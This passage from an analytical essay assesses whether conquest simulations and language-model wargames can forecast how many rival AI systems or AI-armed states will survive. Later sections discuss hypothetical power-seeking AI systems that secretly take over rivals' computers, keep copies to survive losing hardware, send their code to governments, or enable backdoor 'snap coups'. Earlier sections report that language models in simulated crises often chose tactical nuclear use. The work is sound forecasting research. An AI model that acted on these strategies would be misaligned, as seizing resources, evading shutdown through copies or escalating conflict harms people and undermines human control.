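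A model's level also depends on what someone uses it to explain. Zhao and colleagues accept experiments on the program itself as evidence, such as removing a component to see whether the pattern disappears. Cederman did this with new technology and alerts in his 2003 model, and he also compared the model's wars with real ones. The model therefore reaches the lower end of Level 3 as an explanation of war sizes. But he never set the number of surviving powers as a pattern to reproduce, so the model is only at Level 0 as an explanation of polarity.

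Simulations with language models carry an extra risk because their agents can be convincing. Of 35 such studies in a review that Zhao and colleagues cite, 22 relied mainly on whether the behaviour seemed believable. A program may argue persuasively as the German government of 1914 in a simulation where the war spreads for different reasons than the real one did. Evidence about individual agents does not establish what causes the pattern they produce together.

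The scale is still rough. Two reviewers applied earlier versions of it to fifteen simulations with language models. Their agreement in the first round was 0.21, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the second round it was 0.50 for ratings of individual agents and 0.26 for ratings of the overall social pattern. In both rounds, one reviewer put WarAgent, a simulation of the world wars, at Level 3 and the other put it at Level 1. The reviewers also found that their definition of evidence was so broad that many studies could reach Level 3 whatever the quality of their evidence. Zhao and colleagues then turned the scale into a checklist but report no new test of agreement.

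Better evidence for a simulation of polarity would include measured rates of secession after conquest and records of how much help allies sent. A modeller could use these data to set the rules for a test like the one on Europe and ancient China.

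## Have more realistic simulations forecast real events?

Modellers have tried to make simulations more realistic in two ways. Some fit them to measured data on real countries, cities or economies. Others let language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the states. A few of the fitted simulations have forecast real events fairly well over short periods, but none of those forecasts concerned how many powers survive. The experiments with language models have no real forecasting record yet, but they may still be informative because the rivals in a forecast about AI could be language models too.

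A forecasting score means little without a baseline, which is the score a simple rule would get with no simulation. Coups are rare, for example, so someone who always predicts no coup next month is nearly always right.

### Simulated countries and cities

StateSim is a toolset for building simulated countries in which leaders and followers act on values, loyalties and grievances. In *StateSim*, Silverman, Silverman and colleagues (2020) review twenty years of work on it, much of it for US military and intelligence agencies. They built the toolset, so its test results are self-reported.

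In the most demanding test, researchers modelled Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam with data from 2002 and 2003. A contractor for DARPA, the US military's research agency, then used the models to predict five kinds of event, including coups and rebellions, for every quarter from 2004 to 2006. Of these 240 predictions, 88 per cent were right. When the models predicted an event, it happened 68 per cent of the time, and they predicted 84 per cent of the events that happened.

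These three figures imply that an event occurred in about 52 of the 240 cases. Someone who always predicted no event would therefore have been right 78 per cent of the time, so StateSim beat that rule. A tougher rule would be to predict that each quarter will be like the last, because rebellions and repression tend to continue. The statistical models in the same programme, which use patterns in large databases of past events, did better than StateSim.

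Silverman and colleagues accept this. They recommend statistical models for early warning, then StateSim to work out why a country is unstable and what an outside power might do about it. But the test compared the 240 predictions only with what happened under the policies governments actually followed, so it provides little evidence about whether StateSim answers "what if" questions correctly. The events had also already happened by the time of the test. Although the training data stopped in 2003, the country experts who helped build the models may have remembered what came next.

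The other tests were easier. The team compared the simulated and real actions of Thailand's prime minister towards a rebel group in 2004 and found them practically identical by its chosen measure, but this comparison covered only one leader in one conflict. At seven US Army schools, users spent three days with a version of the simulation set in Afghanistan and judged whether its agents were realistic, which tests only whether the agents are believable.

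In *Agents in Conflict*, David Masad used the historical record to choose between theories of how states make decisions. He took two established models of international conflict and changed only the states' decision rule. He then started each version from historical data, ran it forward and compared the results with what had happened. In one model, versions with less than fully rational states explained the record about as well as the rational original. In the other, a version based on Thomas Schelling's ideas about coercion explained it better than the original.

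Masad's baseline was another version of the same model, so his results can rank theories of decision-making but do not show whether any version would beat a simple rule such as "no change". The first result is another example of equifinality.

Researchers who model violence in cities have much better data. Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues built a model of Jerusalem to ask whether rival groups should live apart or together, in *Group Segregation and Urban Violence*. They started it with real settlement data for each of the city's 77 neighbourhoods, as Bhavnani explains in *Social Distance is Key to Explaining Conflict over Urban Areas*. Weidmann and Salehyan built a similar model of Baghdad.

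These models are built to reproduce the pattern of violence within one city, and researchers mainly use them to explore what would happen if the city were different. Bhavnani, Donnay and Reul, in *Evidence-Driven Computational Modeling*, call this "evidence-driven forecasting" but distinguish it from true out-of-sample forecasting, which predicts data the modeller has not used. They also warn that modellers can easily add factors and soon lose track of which ones drive the results. A model like this is much better evidence about Jerusalem than an abstract grid would be. However, it supports an explanation of the city's violence and has no comparable record of predicting future violence there.

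### A success in economics

The clearest forecasting success comes from outside the study of conflict. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues simulated the Austrian economy with millions of agents, including households, a government and firms in 64 industries. They matched the model to official statistics for a given quarter, down to the size of each industry. Then they ran it forward many times with random shocks and compared the forecasts with the real figures for GDP, inflation, consumption and investment.

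The simulation was tested against serious baselines, including statistical models that extrapolate from recent values of the same variables and a model of the type that central banks commonly use. The score was the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Poledna and colleagues concluded that their simulation could "compete" with these models, so it forecast roughly as well as far simpler methods. This was still an advance, because critics had long complained that agent-based models have enough parameters to match any pattern in past data, and the best reply is a good forecast of data the modeller has not used.

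Later work mostly supports the result. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the field, calls the Austrian model the most influential so far. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for building such models, calls its short-term forecasts competitive. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the approach to 38 countries. In its example, Austria from 2015 to 2018, the newer model predicted consumption well, but no model in the comparison predicted investment well.

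*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) offers an explanation of why the approach works. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. The paper's model starts from Austria's table, as Poledna's does, but its agents follow very different rules, under which firms are born, compete and die. It forecasts about as well as Poledna's with a tiny fraction of the computation. The paper concludes that the forecasts' accuracy comes mostly from the table and little from the agents' rules. Two models of one country are thin evidence for this, but the possibility is worrying for anyone whose model consists almost entirely of rules.

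### What a forecast of AI polarity lacks

The economists could measure their inputs, because statistical offices record what every industry buys and sells. They also forecast only a short way ahead and could check a new outcome every quarter. StateSim's inputs were much less precise, but its forecasts could also be checked against many outcomes, all within three years of its data.

Someone forecasting AI polarity has little of this. Some inputs are measurable, such as the computing power each developer owns, but there are no statistics on how easily one advanced AI system could take over another's resources. Nobody has yet seen a contest among such systems run to its end, so there are no past outcomes to test a model against.

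Forecasts may also have to cover a decade or more, and errors accumulate. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each quarter right, provided it got the earlier ones right, its chance of getting all forty quarters of a decade right is about 13 per cent. A model can still reach the right final outcome by the wrong route, and a forecaster may care only about that outcome. But where winners grow stronger, as in the conquest models, one mistaken takeover early on can change everything after it.

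Forecasters could build up a record of predictions about something easier, such as the leading developer's share of computing power next quarter. They would soon learn whether their model predicts better than assuming that nothing changes. Even a good record wouldn't show whether the model could forecast one rival suddenly absorbing another, because that might be unlike anything that happened in the quarters used for testing.

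If the 2026 paper on input-output tables is right, more lifelike rules would not make up for these missing data. Simulations that use language models can test that idea, since these models are the most lifelike agents anyone has put into a simulation of states.

### Replaying the world wars

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had language models play the countries in three historical conflicts. Each agent received a profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policies and public morale, with the real names removed. The agents then reacted to a triggering event, such as the 1914 assassination of the Austrian archduke. They could send messages, form alliances, mobilise and declare war. The team ran each simulation seven times and compared the sixth round with history.

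With GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, the simulation of the First World War scored 77.78 out of 100 for alliances, 54.60 for declarations of war and 92.09 for mobilisation. The mobilisation score is only slightly better than the 87.5 for simply predicting that all eight countries would mobilise. Seven of them did, and the score divides the number of countries on both the simulated and the real list by the number on at least one.

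The score for declarations of war is probably too high because the list of correct answers omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany. That declaration came on 4 August 1914, the last day of the period covered, and only one of the seven GPT-4 runs reproduced it.

A world war broke out in every standard run, even with the older GPT-3.5, which scored 7.83 for declarations of war and produced conflicts as odd as Britain against France. This suggests that a simulation can produce the right overall outcome for the wrong reasons.

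The war can also appear in a simulation because the model remembers it. GPT-4 had read a great deal about 1914 during training and may recognise the story without the names. Hua and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an invented history in which the war never happened. The simulated war still broke out, which they took as a sign that the simulation may not depend on memory. However, they tested GPT-3.5, while the better scores that need explaining are GPT-4's, and 108 examples could hardly erase everything a model had read about the war.

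In a second test, they restored the names and told the agents to follow history. All three models then scored 97.43 for alliances, well above the anonymous runs. Removing the names made a difference, but the test cannot show that it removed all the help from memory. The country profiles also introduce hindsight, because people who knew how the crisis ended chose what went into them.

The Warring States period in China, which ended when Qin conquered its last rival, is the most relevant of the three conflicts to polarity. But Hua and colleagues scored only alliances and mobilisation for it, so their results do not show whether the simulated Qin would have won.

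### A third player, a known end and a chance to talk

Abstract games avoid the problem of remembered history. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a security dilemma, in which both sides prefer peace to mutual attack but each fears that the other will strike first. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing. An agent does best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by staying peaceful while the rival attacks. Any attack ends the game and counts as a war. Otherwise the game ends after ten periods, but the agents don't know about this limit.

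Four models each played this game and three variations of it twenty times, for 320 games in all. War broke out in 65 per cent of the standard games. The share rose to 81.3 per cent with a third agent and to 100 per cent when the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. It fell to 42.5 per cent when the agents could send each other messages.

Chupilkin reads the second figure as support for the view that multipolarity makes war more likely. But a third agent also adds another chance that somebody attacks. If each agent attacked independently with the same probability in both versions, a war rate of 65 per cent with two agents would rise to about 79 per cent with three, which would account for nearly all of the increase. Anthropic's model, Claude Sonnet, is an exception. It started no wars in the standard game but had wars in six of its twenty games with three agents, so its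 behaviour must have changed. The other three models had wars in 52 of 60 standard games and 59 of 60 games with three agents, where the same calculation gives about 57.

There were 52 wars in the standard game and 34 when agents could send each other messages. Oddly, the whole difference arose in the first period, before agents could read any messages: 51 wars began in that period in the standard game and 33 in the game with messages. Perhaps the prospect of talking made the agents more patient, or perhaps the mention of messages in the prompt, the text that describes the situation to the model, made the game sound friendlier.

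Game theorists have a standard argument for attacking when the end is known. Nothing deters an attack in the last period, so both sides will attack then. That leaves no future peace to protect in the period before, so both sides will attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. People in laboratory versions of such games often cooperate until near the end. The models often gave the argument in their written reasoning, sometimes calling it "backward induction". They may have worked it out themselves or repeated it from a textbook.

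The experiment measures how often war starts, not how many powers survive it, because the game ends at the first attack, before any power can conquer another.

### Nuclear crises and Greenland

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear-armed superpowers, with a language model leading each side. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then privately chose one of thirty actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those cases the model had chosen a less extreme action, but a random accident built into the game escalated it. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

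GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a fixed end. It escalated sharply near the deadline, after its rivals had learned to expect restraint. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belongs to a particular scenario, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. With 21 games, a few different results would also change the percentages considerably.

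*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), the largest of these experiments, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a simulation of the live dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, 10.7 per cent of actions were escalatory, such as military posturing or economic pressure. This share rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, with an increase for every model. It was 10.9 per cent when the prompt stressed international law and self-determination instead. A version with Russia as a spoiler had less escalation than the version without, although Adl and Williams had expected more.

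The data behind these figures have a serious flaw. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of the 3,615 game files as coming from a mock program that stands in for a language model, and another 270 as uncertain. Every game confirmed to have used a real language model is in English. The English sample still seems to include 317 mock games, because it has 2,572 observations, the same as the total number of English files. Those mock games are probably too few to produce the jump from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, unless most of them fall under one version of the prompt.

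The flaw is more damaging to another result. In 58 games, the United States got its way over Greenland without coercion, and Adl and Williams call these existence proofs that a peaceful route is available. But 49 of the 58 are in Danish or Chinese, and no game in either language is confirmed to have used a real model. Those 49 may only record a mock program's choices, which cannot show what a language model would do, let alone what Denmark would do.

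### Prompts, models and missing people

The Greenland results depend heavily on a few sentences in the prompt. Other results depend just as heavily on which model is used. An earlier study, *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), asked models how willing they were to order an invasion, in 640 versions of the question that varied the scenario, the chance of victory, public support and several costs. GPT-4o averaged 2.1 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39.1. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company and generation as GPT-4o, averaged 34.9.

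The models agreed much more on which factors should affect the decision. Public support raised the score strongly, and so did a good chance of victory, except with Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the security dilemma too, the models differed enormously in how often they went to war, but they mostly responded to the changes in the same direction. A forecaster can therefore trust the simulations more on whether a condition raises the risk of conflict than on any particular percentage.

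Little is known about whether people would respond in the same way. Neither the Greenland game nor the security dilemma had human players, and Adl and Williams list the lack of a human baseline as a limitation. The indirect evidence is mixed. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Adl and Williams cite work by Fontana and colleagues in which models often cooperated more than people do. If the difference can go either way, a fixed adjustment can't correct for it.

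Researchers could avoid both hindsight and the lack of human players by asking the simulated states to predict events that happened after the models' training ended. None of these experiments did this, so language models have a weaker record as stand-ins for states than StateSim, which was at least tested against 240 real outcomes.

### When the rivals are AI systems themselves

These objections mostly concern using a language model to represent a government. If the forecast is about rivalry among AI systems, a model's unlikeness to a person is no longer a flaw. A model that attacks when it knows the game is about to end may still be a good example of an AI system, even if it imitates a president badly. The experiment then resembles a sample of the systems being forecast, unlike the other simulations of rivalry discussed so far.

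The sample is much smaller than it looks, because the games came from only four models. Across all four versions of the security dilemma, 231 of 320 games (72 per cent) ended in war, but the rates for individual models were 96.3, 85, 75 and 32.5 per cent. Treating the games as independent draws gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 77 per cent. Treating the four models as the sample widens it to between about 28 per cent and the maximum of 100. More games would make the estimates for these four models more precise but would provide little evidence about a fifth.

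Payne found some evidence that a company's models keep their character over time. The three models' strategic "personalities" strikingly resembled those of an earlier generation, which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had studied in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A comparison across the experiments in this section gives less support for this idea.

| Experiment and measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
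|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion question: average willingness out of 100 | GPT-4o: 2.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 39.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: in between |
| Security dilemma: games ending in war | GPT-5: 96% | Claude Sonnet: 33% | Gemini: 85% |
| Nuclear crisis: games with tactical nuclear use | GPT-5.2: 64% | Claude Sonnet 4: 86% | Gemini 3 Flash: 79% |
| Greenland under threat of coercion: escalation index from 0 to 1 | GPT-5.4: 0.14 | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.08 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.16 |

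Anthropic's model was the most warlike of the three in two experiments and the least warlike in the other two. The experiments used different measures and different models, so the table doesn't show whether the change came from the model generation or the game. But a ranking of the companies based only on the nuclear crises would have been wrong for Greenland, in the same year.

Later models may differ even more. By December 2026, all three companies had released newer models than the ones in the table. Developers also read this research, and if they dislike what a model did in a simulated crisis, they can train the next one to behave differently. Publishing a result can therefore help make it out of date. Greater ability changes behaviour too. In WarAgent, GPT-3.5 could not work out that an enemy's enemy might be an ally, while GPT-4 usually could.

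A simulation's results depend on the role each model is given as well as on the model itself. In the nuclear and Greenland games, the models played heads of state and other political actors, with personalities and aims that the experimenter supplied. How a model behaves in such a role is poor evidence of how it would behave outside it. A real rival AI system would have instructions from an owner, or perhaps aims of its own, as well as tools, a memory and something to lose. The security dilemma simulation is closer to rivalry among AI systems because its agents have no country to imitate, but it gives them almost nothing to do.

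The findings most likely to carry over to later systems are those that held for every model tested. All four models went to war in every game if they knew when it would end, and all eight escalated more when the prompt made coercion seem likely. Even these findings may not carry over, because the models come from a few companies that train on much the same text and could all change how they train.

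None of the experiments measured how many rivals survived to the end. A better experiment would put several language models on one of the older conquest maps, remove losers, let provinces secede, and repeat the simulation with each new generation of models. If the number of survivors stayed about the same for five generations, that would be some reason to expect the same from the sixth. If the number kept falling, the trend would be more useful for forecasting than any single generation's result.

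## Does a result about states carry over to rival AI systems?

A forecaster who applies a conquest model's result to AI relies on three assumptions. The first is that the result is robust in the simulation. The second is that it also holds for historical states, and for the same reason. The third is that rival AIs resemble those states in the respects that produced the result.

Cederman's finding that defensive alliances can help a hegemon comes from one model, and nobody has shown it in the historical record. It would carry over to rival AI systems only if they grew by absorbing one another and their alliances slowed that growth. They would not need to resemble states in any other way.

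A forecaster can apply a model directly to AI rivals, without first comparing it with the history of states, if the rivals fit its rules better than states ever did. For example, Axelrod's variation in which every actor can reach every other is unrealistic for most states but plausible for software on a shared network. However, skipping the historical comparison removes the only independent check on whether the model leaves out something important.

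### What writers on AI polarity rely on

Writers on AI polarity have mostly avoided drawing conclusions about rival AI systems from simulations of states. Of the four works described next, two are about rivalry among AI systems and two are about states. None cites a simulation of a state system, so their arguments do not depend on such simulations.

In *The Polarity Problem* (2023), the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many AI systems will survive if several of them seek power for themselves. Their model compares times instead of armies. The leading AI needs an attack time, AT, to prepare a strike that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later by a lag, LT, and then needs a defence time, DT, to make itself safe. Only one AI survives if

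AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the lag is about 15 days and a defence takes about 3. The rival is then usually safe after 18 days. If the times follow bell curves with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 per cent. If the average attack time falls to 15 days, the chance rises to about 75 per cent.

Nobody has measured any of these times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on decision theory, the economics of conflict and cybersecurity research, the last of which suggests that attack is easier than defence when both sides invest little. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect multipolarity to be more likely with more rivals, because the leader has to disable all of them in time and each has more reason to defend itself. Chupilkin found that a third language model made war more common, and this held whichever model one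 left out. The finding does not test the prediction about multipolarity, because the agents had no way to defend themselves.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues directly from a checklist of factors. These include export controls, freely available models and whether powerful AI will keep needing huge data centres. The post mentions history only briefly, saying that systems often centralise to gain economies of scale, then decentralise to gain from specialisation. It calls its discussion of likelihood "highly speculative" and gives no probabilities. Other online forecasts give percentages, but these are their writers' personal estimates.

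In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider the United States and China, using international relations theory, history and expert surveys. A race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could end with one state overtaking another, with a war, or with humans losing control to the AI. In the third case there might be a hegemon, but it would not be a state.

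*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. C is the harm from the catastrophe, on a scale where the benefit of a safe win is 1. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that both states race when C is below about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each does best to pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best to match the other's choice.

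Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in both states' interest, but their model cannot predict whether the winner would become a hegemon, because how much the winner gains over the loser is one of its inputs. They also leave games with more than two players, or with repeated moves, to later work.

### Territory and distance

In most conquest models a state can attack only its neighbours, and distant land yields little income. AI systems on a shared network could attack one another wherever their computers are, and might find distant captured computers about as useful as nearby ones. Axelrod's variation suggests, on thin evidence, that unlimited reach favours hegemony. But every rival could also attack the leader, and allies could help one another from anywhere.

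Engineers can also build new barriers in software. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, the core of an operating system that lets each component use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use. Mathematical proofs establish this isolation, and autonomous systems secured with seL4 withstood a DARPA test. If such software became standard, an AI system might be harder to invade than a state behind a mountain range. The loss of distance could therefore favour either outcome, depending on whether attack or defence improves faster.

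Territory matters more if the rivals are states armed with AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) traces a nation's AI power to chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. An enemy can physically attack several of these, and the paper cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. A state could disable a data centre from far away but would probably have to occupy the land to keep using it. Independent AI systems would need the same hardware, so territory would still matter to them to some extent.

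### Growth without conquest

In the conquest models, a state grows mainly by taking land. Advanced AI might let an economy grow much faster from within, because it could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce still more output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this feedback with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose that two economies start with outputs of 3 and 2, k is 0.01 and t is in years. After 30 years their outputs are 30 and 5, so the larger is six times the size of the smaller instead of one and a half times. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would not have changed. (The larger economy's output becomes infinite after 33 years, so the equation can hold only until growth meets some physical limit.)

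This kind of growth removes the mechanism behind Cederman's finding. A defensive alliance can stop a predator from taking its neighbours' land but not from building data centres at home. The nearest equivalent would be a trading bloc. According to Forethought, countries that trade grow as a unit, so a leader could outgrow the rest only if it, or its own bloc, began with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. If AI raised the American share as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's, the United States would have about 70 per cent.

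The other main obstacle is copying, since a laggard can adopt technology that the leader had to discover. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively concludes that the leader probably could, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. One reply is that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so they would not keep up with a leader advancing at 100 times the normal speed. This reply is much weaker if the laggards have fairly good AI, which could speed up the copying too.

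Sytsma (2026) presents a simulation built for this question in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The simulation tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Across thousands of parameter settings, the gaps sometimes close and sometimes widen into extreme dominance. Dominance does not require AI that improves itself, because wide use can generate data for better AI and profits can pay for more hardware. In a shorter article with the same title, Sytsma adds that a follower can match the leader's models and still lag in using them.

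Sytsma's report does not present its results as forecasts. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under control, and it has only two competitors, so it cannot be used to test whether several followers would combine against a leader. But in the model, fast growth could favour hegemony or leave a balance intact, depending on how quickly followers catch up. This applies whether the rivals are states armed with AI or AI systems themselves, so the premise of slow growth does not carry over to either case.

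### Copies

In a conquest model, a state that loses all its land cannot return, but an AI system could survive the loss of its main data centre if it had a copy elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence could send its code to foreign governments with an offer to help them dominate the world. Defeated rivals could then return and new ones could appear, which would favour multipolarity.

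Copying could also strengthen a hegemon. An empire relies on governors and soldiers who may have other aims, while an AI system could fill new territory with copies that share its own. In the two-parameter example, hegemony becomes permanent if the splitting rate is zero, and an AI made of loyal copies might have a rate close to zero. Copies with different tasks and experiences might develop different aims, though, and nobody knows how quickly. They would also need computers to run on, so an AI that lost access to hardware would have little power, however many copies it had stored.

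States cannot be copied, so this premise holds if the rivals are states. But a laggard could steal a copy of the leader's AI model, which would close part of the gap at once. A state that won the race might also be internally unstable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI, perhaps through a hidden backdoor, overthrows the existing government. Such a coup would resemble secession in the simulations only if it led to a lasting split. Otherwise it would change who ruled the hegemon without creating a second power.

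### Mergers by agreement

Most conquest models let states combine only by force, although one of the newer models allows peaceful integration. AI systems might reach agreement much more easily than states. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade involves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to ensure that employees serve the owners. Two AIs might largely avoid that problem by building a third AI to replace them both.

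*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes such a merger as combining the two AIs' utility functions, the formulas that rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Suppose that two AIs hold resources worth 100 between them. A war would destroy a fifth of these, and the stronger AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all the rest. The stronger can then expect 48 from war and the weaker 32. A merged AI that devoted 55 to the stronger's goals and 45 to the weaker's would give both more than they could expect from fighting.

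If every AI joined such a merger, only one power would remain, even though no AI had conquered another. A forecaster who counts powers would call this hegemony, but the goals of several rivals would survive in it. Weaker AIs could also merge to offset a leader, which would favour a balance of power.

Mergers between AIs may be difficult. Each AI would have to verify that the other had handed over its resources, and today's language models have no explicit utility functions to combine. According to the post on low-cost coordination, an AI that lets humans shut it down could not easily merge with one that does not. Human control might therefore keep rivals separate.

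States have no utility functions to combine, and their governments rarely give up sovereignty voluntarily. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might help countries make binding commitments, which could strengthen alliances and make peaceful unions somewhat more common. Otherwise, the premise that rivals don't merge voluntarily holds fairly well for states.

### Hidden strength

States in the conquest models usually attack when they can see that they are strong enough. AI is much harder to assess, because it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues write. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that war between AI and humans is more likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side may misjudge the other. The same could happen between two AI systems, unless they understand each other better than people understand them.

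In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion, that defence becomes more attractive when rivals are unsure which of them is ahead. An AI that prepares an attack while it is behind may be destroyed before it can strike. The two arguments make different assumptions about bargaining. If rivals can make a deal, good information helps them agree on terms, and hidden strength makes war more likely. If they cannot, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, the leader mainly learns from good information that it is safe to attack.

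Hidden strength also affects balancing, because rivals can ally against a leader only if they know who it is. An AI that secretly gained access to its rivals' computers might win before any alliance formed. The assumption that rivals know who is strongest is also doubtful for states armed with AI, and dropping it could favour either outcome.

### What could hold for any rivals

The best argument for applying results about states to AI systems is that the central arguments about rivalry assume very little about the actors. Waltz's balance-of-power theory assumes only that actors want to survive and that there is no authority above them. Rendall and colleagues point out that the arguments for expecting advanced AI to seek power are similar, since more resources and a better chance of survival help with almost any goal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply Fearon's commitment problem to AI, arguing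 that a lagging AI has no reason to make concessions to the leader to prevent an attack, because the leader would still gain by attacking later.

The feedback in the conquest models may also carry over, because an AI that captures computers has more computing power for its next attack. Captured computers might even be more useful than captured land, because they don't come with a hostile population to govern.

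Sceptics can reply that these general arguments don't depend on a simulation. A simulation adds detail about when several powers last and what alliances do, but that detail comes from its map, slow growth and long series of wars. There would be no such series if a single surprise attack could disable every rival. Even the commitment problem might disappear. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code and so check that a promise will be kept before relying on it.

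The argument for applying results about states to AI systems is strongest for the finding that power concentrates when takeovers are permanent. That finding depends on little besides captured resources making further takeovers easier, so it could well apply to AI systems as long as a defeated system cannot be restored from a copy. The sceptics are more convincing about the other findings. Forecasters have little reason to expect that distance will keep several AI systems in contention, as it did with states, or that alliances will help a dominant system by slowing conquest.

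More of the result carries over to states armed with AI than to rival AI systems, because those states would still hold territory, could not copy themselves and would rarely merge by choice. But they would have nuclear weapons, which the conquest models leave out. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities may survive even if it is far weaker, so the models may exaggerate the risk of hegemony among nuclear powers. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers or block its missiles. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

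## How far should a simulation result move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster reads that hegemony followed in 80 per cent of a model's runs. That figure depends on the mix of settings the modeller chose, as in the earlier example of easy and hard attack. It therefore can't be read as the probability of hegemony among AI systems, even with a few points taken off because the model is about states.

### Why a share of runs is not a probability

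The share of runs that end in hegemony can depend even on how the modeller spaces the settings. Suppose one state in a model conquers all the others whenever an attacker loses less than 10 per cent of its forces in a war, and several states survive when it loses more. If the modeller spreads the runs evenly over losses from 0.1 to 100 per cent, about 10 per cent of them end in hegemony. The share rises to 67 per cent if a third of the runs use losses between 0.1 and 1 per cent, a third between 1 and 10, and a third between 10 and 100. Both are normal ways to cover a range, and the model is the same, so neither share can be the probability of hegemony in the real world.

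In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) warn modellers to distinguish quantities that exist only inside a model from quantities in the real world. They argue that decisions are more robust when based on estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty stated openly, than when based on figures that are optimal only within an imperfect model.

Modellers can test whether the share of runs that produce an outcome can be treated as its probability. In an example from Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, a model forecasts the size of a population some weeks ahead. A bookmaker sets odds using the model's probabilities for each range of sizes, and other people choose which bets to take. If the probabilities are good, the bettors should not be able to win huge sums quickly and consistently. This test needs many outcomes, though, and AI rivalry will have only one final outcome.

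Thompson (2024), in a talk also called *Escape from Model Land*, says we can assess whether a model applies to the real world by checking how well it did in the past or by judging whether its assumptions will continue to be true. Nobody can yet check past forecasts of AI polarity, so a forecaster has to judge the assumptions. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a barometer, which helps predict the weather although it doesn't represent the weather's causes. People can trust a barometer because they can compare its readings with the weather. When a model describes a situation nobody has observed, they have to ask whether its mechanism is plausible.

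### The likelihood ratio

A forecaster can put this judgement into numbers by estimating two probabilities. One is the probability that the model would produce hegemony if AI rivalry really will end in hegemony. The other is the probability that it would produce hegemony even if AI rivalry will not end that way. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, and Bayes' theorem gives

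new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1 and 80 per cent means odds of 4. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. In the cases below, the forecaster starts at 50 per cent, and all the inputs are illustrative.

Suppose a toy model that its maker can easily tune would produce hegemony with probability 0.7 if hegemony is coming and 0.6 if it is not. The 0.6 is high because conquest models tend towards a single winner for reasons unrelated to AI. The likelihood ratio is about 1.17, which raises a forecast of 50 per cent to about 54. The inputs are guesses, but better guesses would not change the result much. Replacing the 0.6 with 0.5 would raise the forecast to about 58 per cent, and replacing it with 0.7 would leave it at 50.

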